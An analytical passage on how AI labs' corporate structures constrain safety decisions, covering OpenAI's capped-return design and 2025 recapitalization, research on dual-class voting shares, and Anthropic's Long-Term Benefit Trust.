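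From 1957, owners in the newer program could also leave it. Scofield, Combs and Barr (2022) explain that a landlord can now leave after 20 years by repaying the original mortgage, and can then charge market rents. In a cooperative, where the residents own the building, two-thirds of them had to agree to leave until the state raised the threshold to 80% in 2021. Max Weselcouch, a housing researcher at New York University, told City Limits that cooperative residents could also make a huge profit by leaving. Yet the Comptroller's figures imply that by 2004 about 27% of the rental apartments in the two programs had left, compared with 4% of those in cooperatives. The voting requirement may not explain the whole difference, because residents had to live with the result and landlords did not. Weselcouch thought anyone designing such a program today would probably not let owners leave at all.

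The 1926 law had no such exit, but nine of its 19 projects in the city had left state control by 2004. According to the Comptroller, the state housing agency let some landlords transfer their buildings to new companies that the law didn't cover, apparently without legal authority. Tenants of Knickerbocker Village sued when its owner applied to leave in 2002. The Comptroller knew of no earlier court challenge to the practice, so for decades the limit on these landlords' profits had depended on whether one agency chose to enforce it.

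## Why did OpenAI's cap on returns not last?

OpenAI capped its investors' returns from March 2019 until October 2025. It ended the cap for all of them in a single transaction, whereas New York's landlords escaped their profit limits one building at a time. The nonprofit, which stood to collect any returns above the cap, agreed to the transaction. By then, investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a change of structure.

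### The design of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab and raised $137 million in cash donations. In 2019 it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take about $10 billion, which donors would not supply. So it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and let investors and staff share its profits up to a limit. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), which argued for changing this structure.

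OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so together they could receive little more than $10 billion. It negotiated the cap separately with each investor. The nonprofit owned everything above the caps. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff, so most of the company's value would go to the nonprofit.

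To guard against self-dealing, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting on payouts or on other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This rule could stop directors from raising the cap to enrich themselves, but it could not stop directors without a stake from raising it if they came to believe that doing so would serve the mission. OpenAI described its commitment to the mission as permanent, but said it might update the structure "as the world changes".

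According to Fried and Reiter, Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the for-profit. Press reports in early 2023 said that it would collect 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. That cap was about seven times its investment, consistent with OpenAI's promise of lower caps for later investors. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that was best for humanity.

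The first reported loosening of the cap came before any public talk of abolishing it. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it in about four years. OpenAI had therefore already decided that the original limit was too tight, even though few of its investors can have been close to reaching it.

### Money with conditions attached

In September 2024, Altman told staff that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year, Fortune (2024) reported. News also broke that month that he planned to end the nonprofit board's control and take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

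OpenAI was then negotiating a funding round, and on October 2 it announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. In some accounts, the investors could reclaim their money if OpenAI had not restructured within two years, and in others their investment would turn into debt. OpenAI did not publish the terms, so it is hard to say which version is right.

Either version would have given the investors strong leverage over OpenAI. In ordinary staged financing, an investor can withhold the next instalment, but these investors could demand back money that OpenAI had probably already spent on computing power. OpenAI would then have had to raise $6.6 billion from someone else to repay them.

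On March 31, 2025, OpenAI announced a larger conditional investment, a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. SoftBank planned to have other investors supply $10 billion of this. The first $10 billion was due in April and the rest at the end of the year. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025.

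So half of the largest private funding round announced until then depended on the restructuring. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's move to a public benefit corporation was at least partly a response to SoftBank's condition, which they describe as a requirement to replace the capped company with one that had no cap. But OpenAI had published its plan three months before it announced the round, so SoftBank's condition can't have been the origin of the plan, though it did make the plan very expensive to abandon.

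### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI's first plan would have removed both the cap and the nonprofit's control. A Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares would have run the business. The nonprofit would have swapped its interest for some of those shares and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI said it removed the cap mainly because it needed money. Its rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. The designers of the 2019 structure had intended this restriction when they made investors accept that the mission came first.

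Critics objected more to the loss of control than to the loss of the cap. Miles Brundage, who had been OpenAI's head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit busy with charity would leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). A coalition that included former employees and legal scholars appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Its appeal, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

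Others objected to the price. In January 2025 the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. In February Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. Musk ran a competing lab and had an obvious interest in making the restructuring harder, but a public bid about three times as high made it awkward for the nonprofit to accept $30 billion.

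### The retreat of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI would still remove the cap on returns. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that the new form would be easier to understand and would help with acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do".

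In the same announcement, Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one lab looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". One possible reading is that competition will hold profits down, so the public no longer needs a claim on an enormous surplus. If so, the cap would rarely limit returns and keeping it would cost investors little. It would also still be useful insurance in case one lab did pull ahead.

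The other reading is that the cap made it harder to raise money. Investors can buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI, so a capped lab must offer them something extra. This is the stronger argument, because venture investors make most of their money from a few huge successes and will pay less for a share that limits their gains from those successes, even if they think gains that large are unlikely. But it supports removing the cap only if OpenAI needed to match its rivals' spending. OpenAI believed it did. Altman wrote that serving all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions, compared with the $10 billion the lab had in mind when it designed the cap.

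The concession on control did not satisfy the opponents. An article by critics in Tech Policy Press argued that the mission would play a much weaker role than before, because choosing a company's directors gives less power than running the company. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought that keeping the existing arrangement would achieve little, since it had already failed to protect the mission. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him accusing OpenAI of rushing risky products to market more than Microsoft or Google did. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to California's attorney general that many of its opponents' legal arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly.

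SoftBank did not object to the nonprofit keeping control. It paid the remaining $22.5 billion in December 2025, after OpenAI completed the restructuring. SoftBank had received the uncapped shares it wanted and evidently didn't need the right to choose directors as well.

### Who received what in October 2025

The recapitalization, which exchanged everyone's old interests for shares in a new company, closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion.

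| Holder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Microsoft | 49% of the for-profit, with a reported cap of about $92 billion | About 27%, with no cap |
| Staff and other investors | Capped interests | 47%, with no cap |

Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI fell, but its new shares were worth about $135 billion on the first day, more than it could have received under the reported cap. Transformer adds that Microsoft reportedly kept its right to roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until a declaration that AGI has arrived is verified. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on its cloud services. Microsoft's rights no longer stop at AGI. OpenAI had also committed to having the nonprofit govern AGI, and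 Not For Private Gain calls the end of that commitment a poignant loss.

The nonprofit gave up its claim on the returns from extreme success in exchange for a large share of the returns from ordinary success. Whether that was a good trade depends on the total of the caps, which OpenAI has never disclosed. If investors and staff could have received at most $1 trillion, the two claims compare as follows, leaving out the nonprofit's old 2% and the new warrant.

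| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the caps add up to C, the nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its new stake whenever the company's value exceeds C ÷ 0.74. If the caps totaled $400 billion, the nonprofit would lose from the exchange once the company was worth more than about $540 billion. The trade gave it money it could use much sooner, and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the chair of OpenAI's board, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. But the 2019 cap was supposed to ensure that most of the wealth would go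 to the public if AGI made one company extremely rich, and the nonprofit now has a claim to just over a quarter of it.

The warrant returns part of that upside to the Foundation. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the higher the price, the more it receives. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares are involved, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the surplus the Foundation has recovered.

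The exchange also made safety delays more expensive for the nonprofit. While OpenAI was worth less than the total of its caps, the nonprofit lost almost nothing if a delay lowered the company's value. Now a six-month delay that lowers OpenAI's value by $3 billion takes about $780 million off the nonprofit's stake. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will also make the nonprofit favor speed. That effect may be modest, because the warrant depends on the share price 15 years later, and a company can recover from a six-month delay in that time. The nonprofit would have a stronger reason to favor speed if the delay let a rival take a permanent lead.

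### Safety rules in place of the cap

The attorneys general obtained a different kind of protection in return for not opposing the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under the final plan, the Foundation appoints every director of the company through a special class of stock called Class N. Anthropic uses the same name for its non-voting shares.

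The usual PBC balancing duty applies to most of the directors' decisions. On safety and security, however, the California Attorney General (2025) obtained a charter rule requiring directors to consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the state, the Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors, has an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. It can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

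In the example of the dangerous flaw, the committee could impose the six-month delay, and the company's directors would have no right to object that stockholders would lose $3 billion. This protection is much stronger than ordinary PBC law, which would let the directors choose either course.

Directors could still take the money into account indirectly. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that its mission requires enormous capital. A director who sincerely believes this can treat $3 billion in lost profit as harm to the mission and vote for release. The Foundation also funds its charitable work from its shares, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this may make profit matter more to its directors.

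The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, who may only observe the company's board meetings. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year. The other committee members therefore began by overseeing a company they also helped direct. California's response was annual training on the separate duties of each role. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people can keep the two roles apart, and adds that the full extent of the committee's powers appears only in a document OpenAI has not published.

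The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 looks like an attempt to do so, but the dismissal lasted only five days.

Shareholders other than the Foundation can dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. With seven directors, that means two. If each share carried one vote, Microsoft alone could have blocked a dismissal, because at the closing it owned more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation. Even with Microsoft's support, a dismissal would have needed nearly half of the remaining shares.

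Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' power to dismiss directors has little effect, because the Foundation can immediately replace anyone dismissed. Investors could not use this power to take over the board. They might still use it to punish one or two directors who had supported a costly delay, and the remaining directors would notice.

The attorneys general are responsible for enforcing these terms. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its special stock. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense, and senior managers must be available to meet state officials every quarter. The memorandum does not give California an explicit veto over these changes, but the state keeps its general power over charities and can take disputes to court in San Francisco.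 The protection depends on officials choosing to use their powers, as with New York's limited-profit housing.

A binding cap leaves investors with no financial reason to oppose a delay, whereas the new rules let them oppose it but require directors to ignore them. Fried and Reiter see the loss of the cap as irrelevant to the guardians' powers, which is legally true. In practice, though, the guardians now have to resist investors who lose money from every delay, however valuable OpenAI becomes.

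### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk tried to have the courts undo the change. He sued in February 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had broken an agreement about OpenAI's founding purpose. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a similar one in federal court in August. In March 2025 the judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial.

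The settlement with the attorneys general did not end Musk's case. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the settlement "a hastily arranged deal" that could not sanitize unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, Gioino reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026).

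The verdict removed the most serious private challenge to the new structure. It did not settle whether 26% was a fair price for the surplus, and the people who might have benefited from that surplus were not represented at the trial. Three weeks later, on June 8, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. By then investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

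Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune in September that OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment, and on how companies and governments could work together (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Staying private spares the company from quarterly earnings forecasts for now. The delay is weak evidence that safety outranks money at OpenAI, since a company may postpone a listing for many reasons and Altman did not give up the plan to go public.

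Going public could put OpenAI's safety rules under the same pressure that ended the cap. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI did not need the public's consent when it first loosened the cap, but California's memorandum can end only with the written consent of both parties, so the company would have to persuade the state.

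### Did financiers force the change?

Investors demanded the cap's removal. OpenAI said they needed conventional shares, and the conditions on the 2024 and 2025 rounds put up to $26.6 billion at risk if the company failed to restructure. But OpenAI's managers were also willing to remove the cap. The company had reportedly loosened it by 2023, and Altman announced the restructuring to staff before the October 2024 round closed. Staff, whose returns were also capped, stood to gain from the removal. Altman received no shares in the recapitalization, despite earlier reports that he would, so personal gain from the deal doesn't explain his support.

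It is unclear from the dates whether Altman or the investors first proposed ending the cap, because he made his announcement during negotiations over the October round. Both probably wanted it. Managers wanted to build on a scale that required ordinary investors, and those investors made uncapped shares a condition of investing. OpenAI could perhaps have kept the cap if its managers had been willing to run a smaller company.

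The December 2024 plan would have ended both the cap and the nonprofit's control, but only the control survived. The attorneys general insisted on keeping it and had the legal power to obstruct the deal, while the investors were willing to invest even if the nonprofit kept control. The investors did insist on removing the cap. The attorneys general asked for a fair price for the nonprofit's claim but did not require OpenAI to keep the cap. Only the nonprofit's board was left to defend it, and the board unanimously approved the exchange.

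## What does research on unequal voting rights show?

Unlike a cap on returns, unequal voting rights leave investors with their full share of the profit, and so with their reason to object to a safety delay, but allow someone else to outvote them. Companies have used this arrangement for more than a century, so researchers know much more about it than about capped returns. They have mostly studied its effects on stockholders' money, and only a few have studied its effects on anyone else.

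Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, trace non-voting common stock in the United States back to 1898. By 1926 critics had persuaded the New York Stock Exchange to stop listing it. Since 1994 the main US exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of stock but have barred listed companies from reducing existing stockholders' votes, so founders who want control have to arrange it before listing. In 2000 about one in ten newly listed US companies gave some shares more votes than others, and by 2025 the figure was about 35%. The recent growth came mainly from venture-funded technology companies still run by their founders.

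### How 10% of the shares can carry most of the votes

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 900, with one vote each. The founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%, but only 10% of the equity.

More generally, an insider who owns a fraction e of the equity in shares with v votes each, when all other shares have one vote, holds this fraction of the votes:

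votes = ve / (ve + 1 − e)

If a founder's shares carry v votes each and the public's carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes when they own more than 1/(v + 1) of the equity. With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 9.1% of the equity, and with twenty, just under 4.8%. If the public's shares carry no votes, the founder needs only one share.

| Founder's equity | Founder's votes if all shares are equal | Founder's votes at ten a share | Founder's votes if the public has none |
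|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 52.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 81.1% | 100% |

Researchers call the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity the "wedge". Some subtract the equity share from the vote share, which gives 42.6 percentage points for the founder with 10% of the equity and 52.6% of the votes. Others divide the vote share by the equity share, which gives a ratio of about 5.3.

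The gap between controllers' share of the votes and their share of the equity determines how much of a decision's cost they bear. Suppose a founder wants to buy a glamorous but unprofitable company. The purchase would cost stockholders $300 million and give the founder enjoyment worth $50 million. A founder who has control with only 10% of the equity would lose $30 million, and so would go ahead. A founder who needed half the equity to keep control would stand to lose $150 million, and so would drop the idea.

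Controlling founders also lose less money by being cautious if they own less of the equity. If a six-month delay costs a lab's stockholders $3 billion, a founder with 10% of the equity loses $300 million and one with 50% loses $1.5 billion. A founder willing to lose up to $500 million to avoid releasing a dangerous model would approve the delay only with the 10% stake. A large gap between voting power and equity therefore reduces what controllers lose by acting on any preference, selfish or public-spirited, though most of the research has looked for selfish ones.

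### What happens to outside stockholders' money

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) presented the first comprehensive list of US dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The study measured value by Tobin's q, the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity and less when insiders had more of the votes.

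A company's value might also affect who owns it. Gompers and colleagues therefore used facts from the time of listing, such as whether the company was named after a person, to predict which companies would have unequal votes. After this correction, the harm from insiders' votes almost disappeared, while the benefit of their equity mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the correction works, since companies named after their founders may be worth more or less for other reasons. But they point out that the benefit of insiders' equity is the only result that holds under every method in the study. Founders' small financial stakes may therefore cause more of the harm than their extra votes do.

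*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examined how the value is lost by looking at what managers did with it. Its largest sample covered 503 companies, where insiders held on average 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the equity. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio of votes to equity. One standard deviation was between 1.5 and 2.1, depending on the sample.

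| Measure | Sample | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Value to outside stockholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 503 companies | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's yearly pay, $3.5 million on average | 150 companies | $1.05 million higher |
| Return on the company's stock in the five days around an acquisition announcement | 410 acquisitions | 1.04 percentage points lower |

The result for cash just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. All three results could also reflect insiders' small equity stakes rather than their votes, because a smaller stake or more votes would raise the ratio of votes to equity.

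The study's best evidence that excess control insulates insiders from investors comes from acquisitions that the stock market reacted badly to. Among the quarter with the worst reactions, companies whose insiders had the least excess control had an estimated 9.3% chance of calling off the deal, compared with 0.6% for companies whose insiders had the most. These estimates rest on only 24 canceled deals, but they suggest that insiders with a lot of excess control can ignore investors' objections, and they might do the same with objections to a safety delay. Masulis and colleagues assume that the market was right about the acquisitions. That assumption is much less reasonable for a safety delay, because the share price leaves out most of the harm an unsafe model could do.

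### Should founders have lasting control?

The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that investors can be wrong even about profit. Investors may not see the value of a founder's plan, and might dismiss the founder before it pays off. Control lets the founder finish the plan, and if it succeeds, all stockholders gain in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani say control protects the founder's "idiosyncratic vision", but accept that it leaves investors more exposed to a founder who is mistaken or dishonest. Their argument supports founder control at a lab whose founders think caution will make it more valuable in the end, but not for the sake of a delay that helps only the public.

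Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, also law professors, oppose perpetual control because a founder's special insight tends to fade as the company and its market change. Founders also often sell shares but keep a majority of the votes, which widens the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity. They have little reason to give up control voluntarily. If equal votes would make a company worth $10 billion more, a founder with 10% of the equity would gain $1 billion, but would refuse if control was personally worth more than that. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore recommend a sunset, a clause that ends the unequal votes after a fixed period unless the other stockholders vote to extend them. At an AI lab, a sunset would return control to investors on a known date, whether or not the lab's models had become less dangerous.

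Dorothy Lund argues for non-voting shares on different grounds. She says small savers and index funds have little reason to study the questions they vote on, so if they bought non-voting shares at a lower price, better-informed investors would decide more of the votes. Her argument supports moving votes to those investors, not giving them all to a founder. It also fits AI labs badly, because the main holders of Anthropic's non-voting stock, such as Amazon and Google, know more about AI than almost any other investor.

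### How the effect changes as companies age

Evidence on companies' value partly supports Bebchuk and Kastiel. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, studied US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. According to Adams and Ferreira, the study matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the single-class companies. From the seventh year, the dual-class companies' q was lower by about 0.2.

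Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early premium. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their share of votes and their share of equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount was concentrated in companies where this gap had grown. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies gave up unequal voting rights within nine years.

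Dual-class technology companies have earned stockholders strong returns in the first few years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that those listed since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class technology companies trailed them by 2.4 points.

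Kim and Michaely, in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found a similar aging pattern in data from 1971 to 2015. Young dual-class companies sold at a premium and were at least as efficient as others. As they matured, their value fell and they lost ground in profit margins, innovation and output per worker.

### Why cause is hard to prove

None of these comparisons shows that unequal votes caused the difference, because companies choose their own voting structure. A company that many investors want to own can demand both a high price and control for its founder, so its high value may explain its unequal votes. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

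The kind of company that chooses unequal votes has also changed. In the 1990s, many were media businesses, family companies or subsidiaries listed by a parent company. A study of 253 dual-class companies from that decade found that they sold at a discount from the start, while Cremers and colleagues found the opposite over a longer period. In more recent data that Adams and Ferreira review, founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class companies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the shares from that of the family.

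A better method is to follow companies that switch. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026), which replaces the earlier paper, compared 186 companies that adopted unequal votes and 224 that abandoned them with companies that kept their existing structure. Before the switch, each group's value had moved in parallel with its comparison group's. In the year a company adopted unequal votes, its Tobin's q rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. The gain lasted about five years and was gone after ten. Abandoning unequal votes had roughly the reverse effect.

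But boards also choose when to switch, and may switch because they expect the company's prospects to change. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing companies on different stock exchanges. Until 1986, the New York Stock Exchange didn't allow its companies to adopt unequal votes, while two rival exchanges did. Companies that switched on the rival exchanges gained about 0.28 in Tobin's q compared with similar companies listed in New York, which could not switch, but only 22 companies switched.

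A rarer test came in 1934, when Belgium's parliament abolished unequal votes. According to Adams and Ferreira, share prices fell slightly at companies that had started out with unequal votes and rose at those that had adopted them later. Even so, they consider the overall research inconclusive about whether unequal votes raise companies' value.

Researchers also disagree about sunset clauses, which end unequal voting rights. Cremers and colleagues think their results support sunsets after seven years or more. Kim and colleagues warn that founders who expect to lose control will put less effort into the company from the beginning.

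### Do unequal votes keep founders in charge?

Founders can defend a safety commitment only while they control the company. Unequal voting rights seem to protect them better from takeovers than from dismissal. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman of 79 venture-funded dual-class companies, each matched with two single-class ones. Other firms bought 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. If unequal votes caused this difference, they offer some protection against amoral drift. But excluding takeovers, chief executives resigned or lost their jobs at similar rates, 7.0% a year in dual-class companies and 7.6% in single-class ones.

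One reason may be that many of these executives never had control. In nearly 60% of the dual-class companies that listed between 1988 and 2017, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes.

A controlling founder can also sell control of the company. A bidder needs about half the shares to take over an ordinary company, but in the example of the 1,000 shares, the founder could hand over control by selling just 100. Some companies prevent this by turning high-vote shares into ordinary ones when they change hands. A study of older companies that adopted unequal votes between 1978 and 1998 found that about half had been acquired by 2004, the same rate as at similar single-class companies. Unequal votes affected who could agree to a sale of those companies, but did not make a sale less likely.

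### Innovation, social responsibility and safety

The research on innovation comes closest to supporting the idea that insulated companies take a longer view. Kim and colleagues found that after companies adopted unequal voting rights, later patents cited theirs more often, and the increase lasted. Most of the increase came from companies that previously had no cited patents. Two other studies link unequal voting rights to more patents. However, Kim and Michaely reported in 2019 that dual-class companies became less innovative as they matured, so the finding has changed as the data and methods improved. A controller may also fund long-term research to release more powerful products sooner.

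The findings on social responsibility are worse. In *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021) found that companies with a larger wedge had lower scores, mainly for how they treated employees and local communities. The link was weaker at companies with plenty of money. Among dual-class companies, those that paid their executives more also scored lower, so Forst and colleagues suspected that insiders were keeping the money for themselves. If so, a rich lab might keep its commitments until it ran short of cash.

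Giving investors more power may even help. *Renewable Governance* (2019) found that, across many countries, companies whose investors had more say in electing directors did better on the environment. It argued that the investors' power was one cause, based on outside shocks to how companies renewed their boards.

Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions*, tested whether a controlling owner's preferences affect a company's carbon emissions. They compared the 2023 emissions of companies in 35 countries outside the United States, some with a controlling owner and some with dispersed shareholders. Few of these owners' values are on record, so the researchers used AI models to rate controlling families' concern for the environment from public information about their donations, advocacy, private investments and political support. The ratings excluded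 the company's own environmental record.

Companies whose controlling families cared little about the environment emitted about 20% more carbon than companies with dispersed shareholders, while those whose families cared a lot emitted about the same. Where cutting emissions was likely to be expensive, family-controlled companies emitted 20% to 40% more, whatever the family's views. Where it was likely to be cheap, companies whose families cared had 35% lower direct emissions, but their total emissions, including those from the energy they bought, were no lower.

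These results suggest that a controller's good intentions have the most effect when acting on them costs little, which is discouraging for a delay that costs $3 billion. However, the results come from a single year and cover many kinds of controlling owner, not only those with unequal votes. *Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability*, an earlier paper by the same team (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2024), found that family companies had lower environmental scores than other companies, but their emissions were no worse and in some settings better.

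There is almost no research on how unequal voting rights affect safety, and no published study seems to compare injuries or product recalls at companies with and without them. Liang, Qi and colleagues found fewer workplace injuries at listed companies than at similar private ones, and linked this to closer attention from the media and regulators. That seems to conflict with the fall in injuries after private equity buyouts of listed companies, though a buyout changes the owner as well as the listing. Neither result isolates the effect of voting rights, and listed companies with unequal votes still get attention from journalists and regulators.

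### What the controller wants

Unequal votes change a safety decision only when the controller and the other stockholders disagree.

| | Other stockholders want to release the model | Other stockholders want to delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller wants to delay it | Unequal votes protect the delay | No difference |
| Controller wants to release it | No difference | Unequal votes prevent the delay |

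The case for unequal votes at AI labs assumes that founders will be more careful than investors. If investors are more careful, unequal votes reduce their influence. *Shareholder Democracy and the Challenge of Dual Class Share Structures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) examined votes at US companies' 2024 annual meetings and found that insiders' extra votes often hid how many outside stockholders opposed management on governance and sustainability.

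Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes. If he opposed a safety measure and every other stockholder voted for it, the measure would get only about 39% of the vote.

Such control also protected Meta's virtual reality project from investors. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds while it spent heavily on virtual reality, and investors blamed its dual-class shares, according to Kim and colleagues. In October the investment firm Altimeter, which later invested in Anthropic, publicly urged Zuckerberg to cut staff and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. About two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, which Zuckerberg may have planned anyway. But its virtual reality division lost $16 billion the following year, more than in 2022. Investors could not make Zuckerberg give up the project he cared about most. A founder who cared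 as much about safety could have protected safety work in the same way.

The same votes let Zuckerberg drop a public commitment. Meta had paid independent fact-checkers to review posts since 2016, and in January 2025 he announced it would stop doing so in the United States. Critics thought he was trying to please the incoming Trump administration. Unequal votes can stop investors from overruling a founder, but the founder can still give in to a government or change their mind.

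Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. In February 2025 xAI published a draft of its safety policy and promised a final version within three months, but took about six to publish it. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Musk owns about 42% of the equity and controls more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. No outside investor is known to have asked xAI to give up its public benefit status or to delay the safety policy.

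## How do Anthropic's share classes and trust divide control?

Anthropic splits control among its seven founders, its other employees and a trust whose members own no Anthropic stock, whereas a single founder holds most of the votes at Meta and at SpaceX. Anthropic's founders got their special voting power only in November 2026, when the company went public. Before that, investors had their own seat on the board and, at least on paper, a way to overrule the trust.

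### The trust of 2023

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C round, and gave it a new class of stock called Class T. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must serve an aim instead of managing money for particular people, as most trustees do. The aim is Anthropic's mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

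Anthropic argued for the trust on the grounds that AI might harm the general public more than any earlier technology, and that the public, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over the harm its decisions cause. PBC status lets directors consider that harm, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so nobody holds them to it. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to also answer to someone other than stockholders. It expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and focus on rare, extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers test a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

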